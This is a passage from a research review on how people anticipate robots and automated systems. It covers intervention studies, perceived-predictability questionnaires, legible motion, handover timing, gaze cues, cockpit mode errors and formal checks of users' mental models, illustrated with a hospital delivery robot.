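People supervising the poor robot let 11.3 per cent of its failures go uncorrected, compared with 2.8 per cent for the good one. They interfered with 2.0 per cent of the poor robot's successes and 9.8 per cent of the good one's. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people leave a robot alone when they trust it. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. Interventions therefore depend on people's tolerance as well as their predictions, so researchers can't assume that people who leave a robot alone expect it to succeed. Interventions are also harder to interpret outside the laboratory, because if a porter grabs a delivery robot, nobody finds out what it would have done.

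Some measures rely on involuntary reactions. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, had 29 people take a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm occasionally approached, stopping anywhere from 25 centimetres from the tablet to right in front of it. Two coders checked videos of the sessions for signs of startle and surprise, including rapid blinks, jerked shoulders, freezing, leaning away and a delayed smile of relief. Their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

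A flinch is good evidence that a movement was unexpected, but not flinching is weaker evidence that someone predicted it, because a slow or distant movement may surprise people without alarming them. Mild reactions are also hard to code. When Kirschner and colleagues slowed the arm near people and tested it on 11 more participants, agreement between the coders fell to 0.65. For the closest approach, one coder saw a reaction in 25 per cent of cases and the other in 50 per cent.

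### How predictable the machine feels

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure perceived predictability, which is how far users feel able to predict a system's behaviour. Schuff and colleagues divide it into three facets. The epistemic facet concerns whether the person has seen enough of the system, so it is low for a visitor on the first day. The aleatory facet concerns whether the system behaves consistently or at random, so it is low for anyone facing a robot that decides at random. The effective facet is the person's overall sense of being able to predict the system, which Schuff and colleagues think covers more than the other two combined.

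Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate statements and cut them to six with the help of experts, interviews and statistics. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the average is their score.

| Facet | What people rate (paraphrased) |
|---|---|
| Epistemic | I have seen enough responses to predict the system; I know from its past responses how it will probably respond |
| Aleatory | The system's behaviour follows a consistent pattern; I can tell why it makes its decisions |
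| Effective | The system behaves predictably; I can tell how it is likely to respond |

In the first study, 200 people saw examples of how a fictional system sorted coloured shapes into two classes, guessed how it would sort three more and then rated it. The five versions of the study differed in the number of examples and the amount of randomness. Ratings differed by about two points between the most predictable version and a largely random one, and the version accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The three facets were closely correlated, at about 0.88 to 0.90, so a single overall score loses little information.

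The second study used a working program that classifies restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It makes systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Average food at best" as positive. Another 200 people saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. Some received explanations, either a heatmap that highlighted the influential words or a bar chart with the same information, and some could also type in their own sentences. Others received no explanation, and their program had medium or high random noise added to its word scores.

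The table shows the size of each effect for people who did not try out sentences of their own, including some who could have but chose not to. The figures for noise are calculated from the coefficients of the statistical models.

| Comparison | Felt predictability (points on the 1–7 scale) | Correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap against bar chart | +0.30 | +1 |
| Heatmap against no explanation | +0.22 | +5 |
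| Bar chart against no explanation | −0.08 | +4 |
| Medium noise against none | about +0.1 | about −15 |
| High noise against none | about +0.1 | about −17 |

Explanations changed how predictable the program felt without reliably improving people's predictions. Heatmaps made it feel more predictable than bar charts did (*p* = 0.010). The advantage of heatmaps over no explanation was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06), and it disappeared among people who tried out their own sentences. The types of explanation did not differ significantly in how many correct predictions people made. These results are at best suggestive evidence that explanations in general create a false sense of predictability.

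The effect of noise is much larger and harder to dismiss. Noise made people's predictions markedly worse, but they did not feel any less able to predict. The analysis may have hidden part of a drop in this feeling, because it held constant people's answers to a similar questionnaire, which correlated at 0.86 with their ratings of felt predictability, and noise could have lowered both. Even so, the simple correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. A modest positive link appeared once the analysis allowed for other factors, including trust, and people who trusted the program more predicted it less well.

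People noticed randomness in the shape sorter but not in the review program. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants used their own reading of a review to guess what the program would decide, and mistook that for understanding the program. They couldn't do this with the shape sorter, because people have no intuitions about whether a red triangle belongs in class A. If this explanation is right, questionnaires will be least reliable for machines whose tasks people know how to do themselves, such as getting through a doorway.

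People's ratings of a machine can also differ from how they act toward it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which people carried out requests with irreversible effects from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy.

### Estimating expectations from demonstrations and corrections

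A robot's designers can't test people's forecasts of every movement it might make, so they need a model of what people expect. Such models often assume that the observer and the robot share a cost function, a rule that assigns a penalty to every path for its length, delay or closeness to people. In these models, the observer expects the path with the lowest cost, and the robot is predictable when it takes that path. The assumption is least plausible for a non-aligned machine, whose costs the observer can't see and probably doesn't share.

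Pagliarani and colleagues propose estimating expectations directly. For a known goal and a given situation, researchers collect demonstrations of the movement that people would choose or endorse. They fit a probability distribution to these, written here as *D*(*ξ*), where *ξ* is a complete movement. Next they let the robot act, record when people intervene, and estimate *q*(*ξ*), the probability that people would let a movement run its course. The combined estimate is

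$$\hat{p}(\xi) \propto D(\xi)\,q(\xi)$$

Suppose that when people demonstrate how the robot should approach the doorway, 60 per cent stop short, 30 per cent creep forward and 10 per cent press on. When the robot itself acts, people leave it alone in 95 per cent of cases if it stops short, 50 per cent if it creeps forward and 10 per cent if it presses on. Multiplying the two figures for each action and rescaling the results to total 100 per cent gives 78 per cent for stopping short, 21 for creeping forward and 1 for pressing on. By this estimate, a robot that presses on is very unpredictable, even if doing so minimises its own cost function.

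The method avoids the shared-cost assumption because it doesn't use the robot's costs in the calculation. One technique that Pagliarani and colleagues suggest for fitting the demonstrations does infer a cost function, but that function explains people's choices and need not match the robot's. The robot's score is the average log probability of its movement under the fitted model, which is the logarithmic score again, with the model as forecaster.

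The main weakness of estimating expectations from demonstrations and interventions is that what people would choose or allow may not be what they expect. For example, a porter who has watched a robot barge through the doorway every morning expects it to barge and may still grab it. The intervention would count as evidence that barging is unpredictable, even though the porter predicted it and objected to it. Wang and colleagues' findings add to the problem, because people's readiness to intervene depends on how competent the robot has been. Demonstrations are also limited because a person can't easily show how a wheeled box should turn. Pagliarani and colleagues call the estimates proxies and want researchers to check them in new situations against questionnaires, forecasts and intervention rates.

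### Rare events

All these measures are weakest on rare failures, which matter most. Suppose the delivery robot fails to stop once in 1,000 meetings on average. One observer puts the chance that it will stop at 99.9 per cent, which is correct, and another puts it at 99.99 per cent. A test of 100 meetings has a 90 per cent chance of containing no failures, in which case the overconfident observer scores better. The test would need about 3,000 meetings to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one failure.

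The analysis of a behavioural experiment can leave out rare events. Kirschner and colleagues saw by far the most startle and surprise on the robot arm's unexpected first approach. They excluded that trial when calculating how the risk of a reaction depends on speed and distance, because they wanted to model people who know that the robot may approach. That is reasonable for factory workers, but less so for hospital visitors, who are often encountering a robot for the first time.

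Questionnaires are no better suited to the problem. The six statements are about usual behaviour, so someone could truthfully agree with all six the day before an accident. People giving demonstrations don't include sudden lunges, so the probability that the fitted distribution assigns to lunges comes almost entirely from the choice of statistical model rather than from data.

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that one unexplained lunge by a robot may outweigh many ordinary trials, and recommend that researchers report rare and extreme behaviour as well as typical performance. They also want studies to last longer than a single session, because a robot's hardware wears while its users grow more confident with every uneventful day. They worry most about users who trust a robot too much after many routine handovers.

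## Which features of a machine's movement help people anticipate it?

A visitor who meets the delivery robot for the first time does not know what the amber lamp means and can only watch it move. How much that helps the visitor anticipate the robot depends on physical quantities that engineers can measure and largely choose.

| Feature | What people can work out from it | How researchers measure it |
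|---|---|---|
| Speed | When the machine will arrive | Average and peak speed |
| Acceleration and jerk | Whether it is about to start, stop or turn | Rate of change of speed; rate of change of acceleration |
| Path shape | Where it is going, or on which side it will pass | Extra distance or turning compared with a direct path |
| Timing and pauses | Who will move first | Delay between the machine's movement and the person's |
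| Gaze and heading | The direction of its next movement | Angle of the eyes, head or body, and how early it changes |
| Reach and stopping distance | Where it is safe to stand | Farthest point an arm can touch; distance covered before a full stop |

### Predictable motion and legible motion

Roboticists distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it is what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the two to handwriting. People write predictably in a diary, out of habit and with little effort, and legibly when someone else has to read it.

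If *ξ* is a path, *g* is the robot's goal and *ξ*₀→ₜ is the part of the path that the observer has seen so far, then

$$\text{most predictable path} = \arg\max_{\xi} P(\xi \mid g)$$

$$\text{most legible path} = \arg\max_{\xi} P(g \mid \xi_{0 \to t})$$

Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities, in the same way as it let the porter work back from the robot's turn to its goal.

Suppose a robot is going to the ward, whose door is next to the laundry's at the end of a corridor, and an observer thinks it equally likely to be going to either. The observer expects a direct path with probability 0.6 if the robot is going to the ward and 0.4 if it is going to the laundry. After seeing a direct path, the observer therefore puts the probability of the ward at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60 per cent. For an exaggerated curve towards the ward's side of the corridor, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.05, so the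 probability of the ward becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. The curve makes the goal clearer because it is four times as likely if the robot is going to the ward as it is if the robot is going to the laundry. But someone who already knew that the robot was going to the ward would have thought the curve only a third as likely as the direct path.

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa use

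$$\text{Predictability}(\xi) = e^{-C[\xi]} \qquad \text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(g \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

Here *C* is the cost that the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of the path, and *f*(*t*) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. If *f* falls at a constant rate to zero, the first half of the movement counts for three-quarters of the legibility score. A direct path that leaves the observer 60 per cent sure of the robot's goal until halfway, and certain afterwards, scores 0.70. The curved path, which raises the first figure to 80 per cent, scores 0.85.

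A program that maximises this score starts from the direct path and bends it away from the other goal, without being explicitly programmed to exaggerate. But if three objects stand in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, the direct path is the most legible, because bending to either side would suggest the wrong object. The program may also move an arm closer to an obstacle than people expect if that makes the goal clearer.

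### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the two scores on 432 people recruited online. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person, each reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earned a higher score for being right sooner. Scores averaged 6.75 for exaggerated paths and 5.73 for direct ones, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. Ratings were 0.8 points higher for direct paths.

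Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. The direct path was clearly more predictable for the dot, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, they got five different answers, so a designer could not have matched everyone's expectations with a single motion. One person thought HERB would have to swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object with its big hand, another thought it would move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

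In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa made the dot's path increasingly exaggerated by raising a limit on how inefficient it could be. Across 297 responses, legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and levelled off from there to 320. They then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was going to neither object. The formula can't predict this because it allows only the listed goals as possible destinations.

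These were all videos, and nobody had to do anything about the robot. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, put 18 people to work beside a real one in 2015. The robot fetched coloured cups for tea orders, and the participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and collect the matching ingredients. Coordination went best when the robot exaggerated its reach and worst when it used a standard planner that only avoids collisions and may twist the arm about on the way. Some people thought that the twisting arm was searching for something or trying to deceive them. (The researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several paths from that planner, so the result shows how badly such motion can turn out, not how bad it usually is.)

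Participants also rated the exaggerated reach as more predictable than the direct one, which contradicts the definitions. They seem to have decided afterward that they had expected whatever was easy to work with. In a follow-up where people did not need to infer the goal, they found the direct reach more predictable. Ratings that people give after working with a robot may therefore be a poor measure of what they expected beforehand.

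### Guessing the rest of a plan

Sometimes people know a robot's goal but not how it will go about it. The porter may know that the robot has to visit five wards this morning without knowing in what order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, define the *t*-predictability of a plan as the chance that someone who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions will correctly guess all the rest:

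$$\mathcal{P}_t = P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

*S* is the starting point, *G* is the overall goal, and *T* is the number of actions. When *t* is 0, the formula gives the ordinary predictability of the whole plan.

Fisac and colleagues calculate the probability with the exponential formula for approximately rational action, using costs in place of rewards. At the setting they chose, each extra unit of cost makes a way of finishing about 2.7 times less likely. Suppose the robot's shortest route begins with a ward from which it could finish in two ways, costing 30 and 31 units. The observer gives the lower-cost one a probability of 73 per cent. If the robot starts with a different ward, and the two ways of finishing cost 32 and 36 units, the lower-cost one gets 98 per cent. Starting there makes the round slightly longer, but nearly all of it is obvious to the observer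 after one stop.

Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people and 15 maps, each with five or six targets. Participants watched a robot visit none, one or two of the targets, then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. One planner took the shortest route. The second chose the route that would be clearest after one target, and the third chose the route that would be clearest after two. People generally predicted best when the planner's assumption matched the number of targets they had seen the robot visit, although after two targets the second and third planners did not differ significantly. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's success rates was 0.87. The maps favoured finding a difference because the researchers had picked those where the planners should differ most.

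People did not always like a robot that was easier to predict later on. The planner designed for two observed targets often began with moves that looked senseless, and some people found it misleading even when they predicted it well. The planner designed for one target did better. In a further experiment, 14 people steered a small robot around a room to disable sensors before a larger, autonomous robot reached them. They succeeded more often when the larger robot used the one-target planner than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it.

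The same idea applies to a single movement. According to Fisac and colleagues, a robot that can choose between a wide passage and a narrow one should take the narrow one, because the rest of its path can then vary less.

### Which side will it pass on?

Knowing a robot's destination may be of little help to someone walking towards it, who needs to know whether to step left or right. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* compares these two kinds of information. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two metres wide, sticking coloured labels on a board at each end, while a robot travelled the other way at 0.33 metres per second. The robot used five steering methods in turn.

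To find out when each encounter stopped being a conflict, the researchers calculated at every moment how close the two would come if both kept their current speed and direction:

$$\text{predicted gap} = \lVert \Delta p + \tau\, \Delta v \rVert$$

Δ*p* is their relative position, Δ*v* their relative velocity and *τ* the time until they would be closest. The conflict counted as resolved once the predicted gap stayed above 0.8 metres. Suppose the porter is walking at 1.1 metres per second and the robot is four metres away, 30 centimetres off the porter's line. If both carry on, the predicted gap is 30 centimetres. If the robot starts drifting aside at just 0.2 metres per second, the predicted gap rises to almost 90 centimetres, nearly three seconds before they pass.

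| What the robot's path signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach (seconds) | Robot's share of the avoidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side already emerging | 1.63 | 23 |
| Passing side, chosen to suit the person's likely side | 1.16 | 19 |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 1.22 | 18 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 | 14 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9 |

Signalling the destination was no better than signalling nothing, which is not surprising in a hallway with only two ends. People changed speed less abruptly beside the robots that signalled which side they would pass on. Most encounters ended with the person and robot passing on the customary side, but convention can't explain all of the benefit, because the robot that picked a side at random still resolved conflicts about a second earlier than the robots that signalled no side.

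However, the predicted gap depends on both the person and the robot, so a robot that moves aside early widens it even if the person hasn't noticed. Some of the extra second may therefore come from the robot getting out of the way rather than from people anticipating it. Participants' answers about how quickly and accurately they could tell the robot's destination did not differ significantly between the five methods.

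Another 45 people did the same task while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly, but the two adaptive methods still resolved conflicts 2.35 and 1.78 seconds in advance, compared with 0.81 seconds for the robot that signalled nothing. The distracted participants gave all three robots similar ratings.

### Speed, smoothness and handovers

To predict when a robot will arrive, people need to know its speed as well as the shape of its path, and they need to be able to follow changes in that speed. At a steady 0.33 metres per second, a robot three metres away will arrive in about nine seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, it will arrive in two seconds, barely enough time for someone with a loaded trolley to stop. Speed matters most close up, where Pagliarani and colleagues note that a rapid approach may startle people.

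Handing over an object is a convenient test of timing, because the receiver has to start reaching before the giver has finished. When people reach for something, their hands speed up and slow down smoothly. A common model of this is the minimum-jerk profile, which keeps the total squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as low as possible. For a movement of length *D* and duration *T*, the distance covered by time *t* is

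$$x(t) = D\left[10\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^3 - 15\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^4 + 6\left(\tfrac{t}{T}\right)^5\right]$$

The hand's speed peaks exactly halfway through the movement, at 1.875 times the average. Someone who sees it begin to slow down can therefore tell that half the movement is over.

In *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks* (2008), Huber, Rickert and colleagues had a robot arm hand wooden cubes to 12 people. In one condition, the arm used the smooth minimum-jerk profile. In the other, it moved as industrial robots conventionally do, with each joint accelerating at a constant rate, holding a constant speed and then decelerating at a constant rate. Reaction time, measured as the delay between the robot's peak speed and the person's, averaged 0.39 seconds with the smooth profile and 0.50 with the conventional one. It shortened over successive handovers only with the smooth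 profile. People felt safer with the smooth arm but didn't think it moved more like a human.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to smoothness. The conventional arm also followed a curved path and reached a peak of 1.46 metres per second, against 0.97 for the smooth one, so people may have been reacting to its speed or its route. The analysis included only eight of the 12 participants. Huber and colleagues left out three of the other four because they slowed down in mid-reach and then sped up again, so their reaction times could not be compared with the others'. These three may have had the most trouble anticipating the robot.

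Keenan and Dessing (2025) used virtual reality to separate speed profiles more carefully in *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*. Participants took a peg from a virtual robot arm with a magnetic tool. The arm used a minimum-jerk profile, a constant speed, a constant acceleration or a profile that sped up and slowed down twice. It stopped at slightly different depths each time and waited only 0.55 seconds before withdrawing, so people could not simply wait for it to arrive before reaching. Smooth profiles helped, but the benefit seemed to come from the final deceleration rather than from human-like movement in general.

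If that holds outside virtual reality, it is useful to makers of machines that look nothing like people. A box on wheels can't imitate a human arm, but it can brake gradually. (Braking is also one of the cues that pedestrians get from cars.)

### Who moves first, and what a pause means

In a study of 24 people, Keenan and Dessing found that participants reached for a peg faster and in a straighter line when the robot moved first than when it waited for them or synchronised its progress with theirs. A waiting robot gives the other person no movement to anticipate. In a further experiment, the peg rotated on its way, and people did better when they could see early which way round it would end up.

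This is encouraging for encounters with machines that do not share people's goals, because the robot that set off first did not adjust to the person. It only had to be early and consistent. Consistency also helps because people learn from one handover to the next. *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* (Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues, 2013) modelled receivers as combining what they see of the moving hand with an expectation that they update after every trial, and the model closely matched people's behaviour.

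Pauses are much harder to interpret. As Pagliarani and colleagues note, a robot that hesitates may be acting cautiously, giving way, working out a new plan or failing. The porter who stepped in front of the robot with the jammed wheel thought it was giving way. A pause helps people anticipate a robot mainly when another cue, such as a turn to one side, shows why it has paused.

### Gaze, heading and humanoid robots

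People look where they are about to act, so their eyes show where they will act before their hands do. Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018), in *Action Anticipation*, filmed an actor who picked up a ball and either handed it to one of three people or placed it on the table in front of one of them. They stopped the film at different moments and asked 55 viewers which of the six actions was coming. When the film stopped just after the actor's eyes moved, viewers named the right action half the time, compared with one in six by chance. They got the direction right 85 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance at telling giving from placing.

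The researchers then programmed the humanoid robot iCub to move its eyes, head and arm in a similar way and showed films of it to 20 people. Viewers were almost always right when they could see the eyes and head. When the whole head was blurred, leaving only the arm as a cue, accuracy fell below 85 per cent. Viewers found the robot easier to read than the actor, perhaps because its black eyes stand out against a white face.

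iCub's eyes were informative only because its programmers had made them so. A person has to look at a shelf to take something from it, whereas a robot may have cameras all round its body and decorative eyes. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a humanoid may look at one person while reaching towards another, in which case its gaze makes people's predictions worse.

Robots without faces can use their whole bodies to signal what they will do next. Cohen and colleagues found that their four-legged robot was much easier to predict when it leaned or gestured. They cite recent design guidance that recommends preparatory body movements for such machines.

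### Learned motion

In most of these experiments, engineers knew what the robot would do because they had written down its cost function or speed profile. A robot that learns to move from data has no such formula to inspect. Researchers have begun to build legibility into the learning process. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the earlier work's definitions to diffusion models, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The aim is to let designers control how strongly the path expresses the robot's goal.

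A robot with an obvious goal can still surprise people through jitter, abrupt replanning or implausible recoveries, according to Pagliarani and colleagues (2026). They want developers to test learned behaviour when something blocks the robot's view or a person moves ambiguously, because the robot may then suddenly switch plans. They also recommend that a robot move more predictably as it becomes less certain. These are proposals and not yet experimental findings, but the last one could help the porter, who is likely to be uncertain at the same moments as the robot.

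### When people don't know the goal

Predictable motion and *t*-predictable plans help only people who know the machine's goal. Legible motion helps people who don't, as long as they know which goals are possible. For example, a visitor who doesn't know that a robot has a charging station may see the robot swing towards it and conclude that the robot is going to the lift next door.

Other cues help even when people don't know the machine's goal. The hallway experiment suggests that people can use a robot's early move to one side in this way. They can also see that a slowing arm is about to stop without knowing why. These cues work because a machine can't change its speed or direction instantly. If its greatest possible acceleration is *a*, then after *t* seconds it can be no farther than ½*at*² from where it would have been at its current speed and direction. With an acceleration of one metre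 per second squared, that is about 13 centimetres after half a second, but two metres after two seconds. So even someone unfamiliar with the robot can predict its movement over very short periods.

Stopping distance follows from the same limit. A robot that is moving at speed *v*, takes *t*ᵣ seconds to react and brakes at a rate *b* needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A machine with a reaction time of half a second and braking of one metre per second squared needs one metre to stop from one metre per second, but three metres from twice that speed. Safety standards use similar quantities to set required separation distances. An onlooker can see the machine's speed but not its reaction time or brakes, and may not realise that doubling the speed triples the stopping distance. Reach can be just as hard to judge, because a folded arm doesn't look long. The people who imagined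 HERB's movements disagreed about what its arm could do.

Heading predicts where a machine will go better for some machines than for others. A robot with two ordinary driven wheels has to turn before it can move to one side, so its heading limits where it can go next. A robot with wheels that roll in every direction can slide sideways without turning, so people who rely on its heading may step into its path.

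## Which features of a machine's functions help people anticipate it?

A robot's momentum makes its movement predictable for a second or two. To predict further ahead, the porter needs to know which actions the delivery robot can take, what makes it switch between them, and when it fails. Engineers can measure most of this. They can count the robot's actions and modes, check whether each mode looks different from outside, and time the robot's responses. They can also test how often the same input produces the same response, map the conditions in which the robot fails, and record how often any of this changes.

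### What a machine can do and what it looks able to do

A machine's repertoire is the set of actions it can perform. It depends on the machine's medium, van Lier and colleagues' term for whatever the machine acts with, such as wheels, a gripper, a screen or a voice.

Knowing which actions a machine can perform is most useful for ruling actions out. If a delivery robot has wheels and no arms, a porter can be sure that it will not pull linen off a trolley, whatever its goal or software. But knowing that a machine has few possible actions is not enough to predict which one it will take. A robot that chooses at random between going and waiting is harder to predict than one that has fifty possible actions but always performs the same one in the same place.

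People seldom get a list of what a machine can do, so they guess from its form, which is van Lier and colleagues' term for what its appearance or name signals about its possible actions. People expect a humanoid robot to walk, sit and pick up boxes, and to pick them up roughly as a person would. But the joints of Atlas, a humanoid made by Boston Dynamics, have more freedom of movement than a person's, so it can stand up in ways that no human could. Someone standing at a distance that would be safe beside a person might be in its way.

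Makers can reduce such mismatches by removing features that suggest abilities the machine lacks, such as eyes that can't see. They can also restrict a machine to movements that suit its shape, although limiting Atlas to human movements would give up some of the benefit of its joints. Where a mismatch must remain, van Lier and colleagues recommend demonstrations and explicit descriptions. They do not test these remedies, but Thellman and Ziemke's curtain experiment gives some reason to expect demonstrations to help, because most of the improvement came after participants had watched the robot once.

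### Losing track of the mode

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. If the delivery robot gave way at the doorway on routine rounds but not when carrying blood to an operating theatre, it would have two modes. A person makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another.

Much of the evidence on mode errors comes from airliners. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots work with the Flight Management System, a computer they can program to fly the aircraft from take-off to landing. The system offered at least five ways of changing altitude, each with its own rules. Earlier automation changed mode only when instructed to, but this system could also change mode by itself, for example on reaching a preset altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe state.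 Pilots could therefore lose track of the mode even when they hadn't touched anything.

The same input could also have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods describe how this contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore. During the descent, a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft had come within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, the new selection also switched the computer to "open descent" mode, and the engines went to idle. To hold its speed without power, the aircraft had to descend far too fast, and in this mode the computer did not apply any programmed altitude limits. The crew discovered what had happened only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

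Sarter and Woods also had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission designed to test their understanding of the system. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision, and 14 of the 20 thought that at least one inappropriate method would work. Only five knew when to expect the signal that the mode for abandoning a landing was available. The mission concentrated on awkward situations, so these figures do not describe ordinary flights.

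Some pilots could describe the modes correctly afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. Others entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it. A human colleague would have understood what they meant, but the aircraft did not respond, which surprised them.

The simplest remedy is to build machines with fewer modes. Sarter and Woods also suggest training pilots to use their knowledge in realistic situations, and signalling mode changes through sound or touch, because pilots' eyes are often busy. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give more general advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from practitioners. They recommend making each signal easy to tell from those around it and showing the present state alongside past and expected ones. On the delivery robot, a chime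 could mark each change of mode for people nearby, and a lamp could show the current mode to anyone who arrived later.

### When practice cannot help

Training and attention help only if the machine gives people enough information to predict it. Engineers can check this mathematically using formal verification, which means proving that a model of a system does or does not have a desired property. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews the use of this method to study how people and automation interact.

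One such method asks whether a user's simplified picture of a machine is good enough for the user's task. A real machine may have thousands of internal states, and nobody needs to know them all. Let *δ*(*s*, *e*) be the state that the machine enters from state *s* when event *e* happens, such as a button press. Let *m*(*s*) be the state that the user takes the machine to be in, and let *k*(*s*) be whatever matters about state *s* for the user's task. The simplified picture predicts the machine correctly if, for any two states *s* and *s′* and every event *e*,

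$$m(s) = m(s') \;\Rightarrow\; k(s) = k(s') \ \text{ and } \ m(\delta(s,e)) = m(\delta(s',e))$$

If two states look the same to the user, they must be equivalent for the task, and any event that follows must lead from both to states that also look the same as each other. If the user can't detect an event, such as an internal timer running out, that event must leave *m* unchanged. The user's model must also include every action the machine allows and no others. A computer can check these conditions by running the model of the machine and the user's model side by side through every possible sequence of events and looking for a disagreement.

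Suppose the delivery robot has a screen, a single button and two modes in which it stands still.

| Internal mode | Screen | What the robot does when someone presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an obstacle | PAUSED | Reverses one metre |
| Waiting for a lift | PAUSED | Drives forward |

The porter finds the robot standing in the corridor and wants to know which way it will go if he presses the button. The two modes look the same to him, but the button leads to movements he can easily tell apart, so the condition fails. If 60 per cent of pauses are for obstacles, and nothing else he can see or remember indicates the mode, his best forecast is a 60 per cent chance that the robot will reverse, which gives an average Brier penalty of 0.24. With practice he will learn the 60 per cent figure, but his average penalty won't fall below 0.24.

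A manual that explained both modes wouldn't help either, because the porter could not tell which explanation applied. The makers would have to show different words on the screen in each mode or make the button do the same thing in both. But if the porter had seen the robot stop for a trolley, he could work out the mode from memory, and he would then think of the robot as having two states instead of one.

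Whether the condition holds also depends on the task. A supervisor at a desk who only needs to know whether the robot is moving can treat reversing and driving forward as the same, so the word PAUSED is enough to predict what the button will do. Designers can use the condition to work out how much detail they can safely hide from each kind of user.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a correct prediction, because people may not look. The cockpit at Bangalore had mode indications, but according to Sarter and Woods, the pilot did not expect a change and may not have been watching the indications closely. The check also requires a complete model of the machine's states. Engineers can write one for a simple controller, but a robot that learned its behaviour from data may not have a manageable list of states to check.

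### Delay and pace

Response delays make modes harder to follow. Sarter and Woods observe that people using early automated systems tended to notice a wrong setting quickly, whereas in newer systems a wrong setting might have no visible effect for a long time. Even a short delay can mislead people. Suppose a button switches the delivery robot between going and waiting, and the robot takes two seconds to react. The porter presses the button, sees nothing happen and presses it again, which cancels the first press, so the button seems to him to do nothing. A click or a light when he presses the button would solve this even if the robot reacted no faster.

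A machine can also act too quickly for people to follow. In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) had people and a software agent collect coloured blocks together in a simulated building. In a pilot run, the agent moved and sent messages so fast that the two participants found the task overwhelming. The researchers slowed it down and spaced its messages two seconds apart.

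In the main experiment, the task paused from time to time and 27 participants predicted what the agent would do next. They were right 82 per cent of the time when the agent reported only what it had found, 89 per cent when it reported only what it was doing, 85 per cent when it reported both, and 89 per cent when it also gave its reasons. None of these differences was significant, but with only six or seven people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The task was also simple, and the agent already moved at a pace that people could follow.

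### The shape of the failures

A machine's error boundary separates the situations it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game about a factory line to test which error boundaries people can learn. An imaginary AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players could accept the label or press a button that computed the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and got nothing for using the button. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so players could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

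These payments show how much that knowledge is worth. If Marvin is right 80 per cent of the time, a player who always accepts its labels earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who knows exactly when Marvin errs, and uses the button then, earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents. If a more accurate version were right 90 per cent of the time but made its mistakes at random, nobody could anticipate them. A player would then do best to accept every label, earning 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents, which is less than the less accurate machine yields to someone who has learned when it fails.

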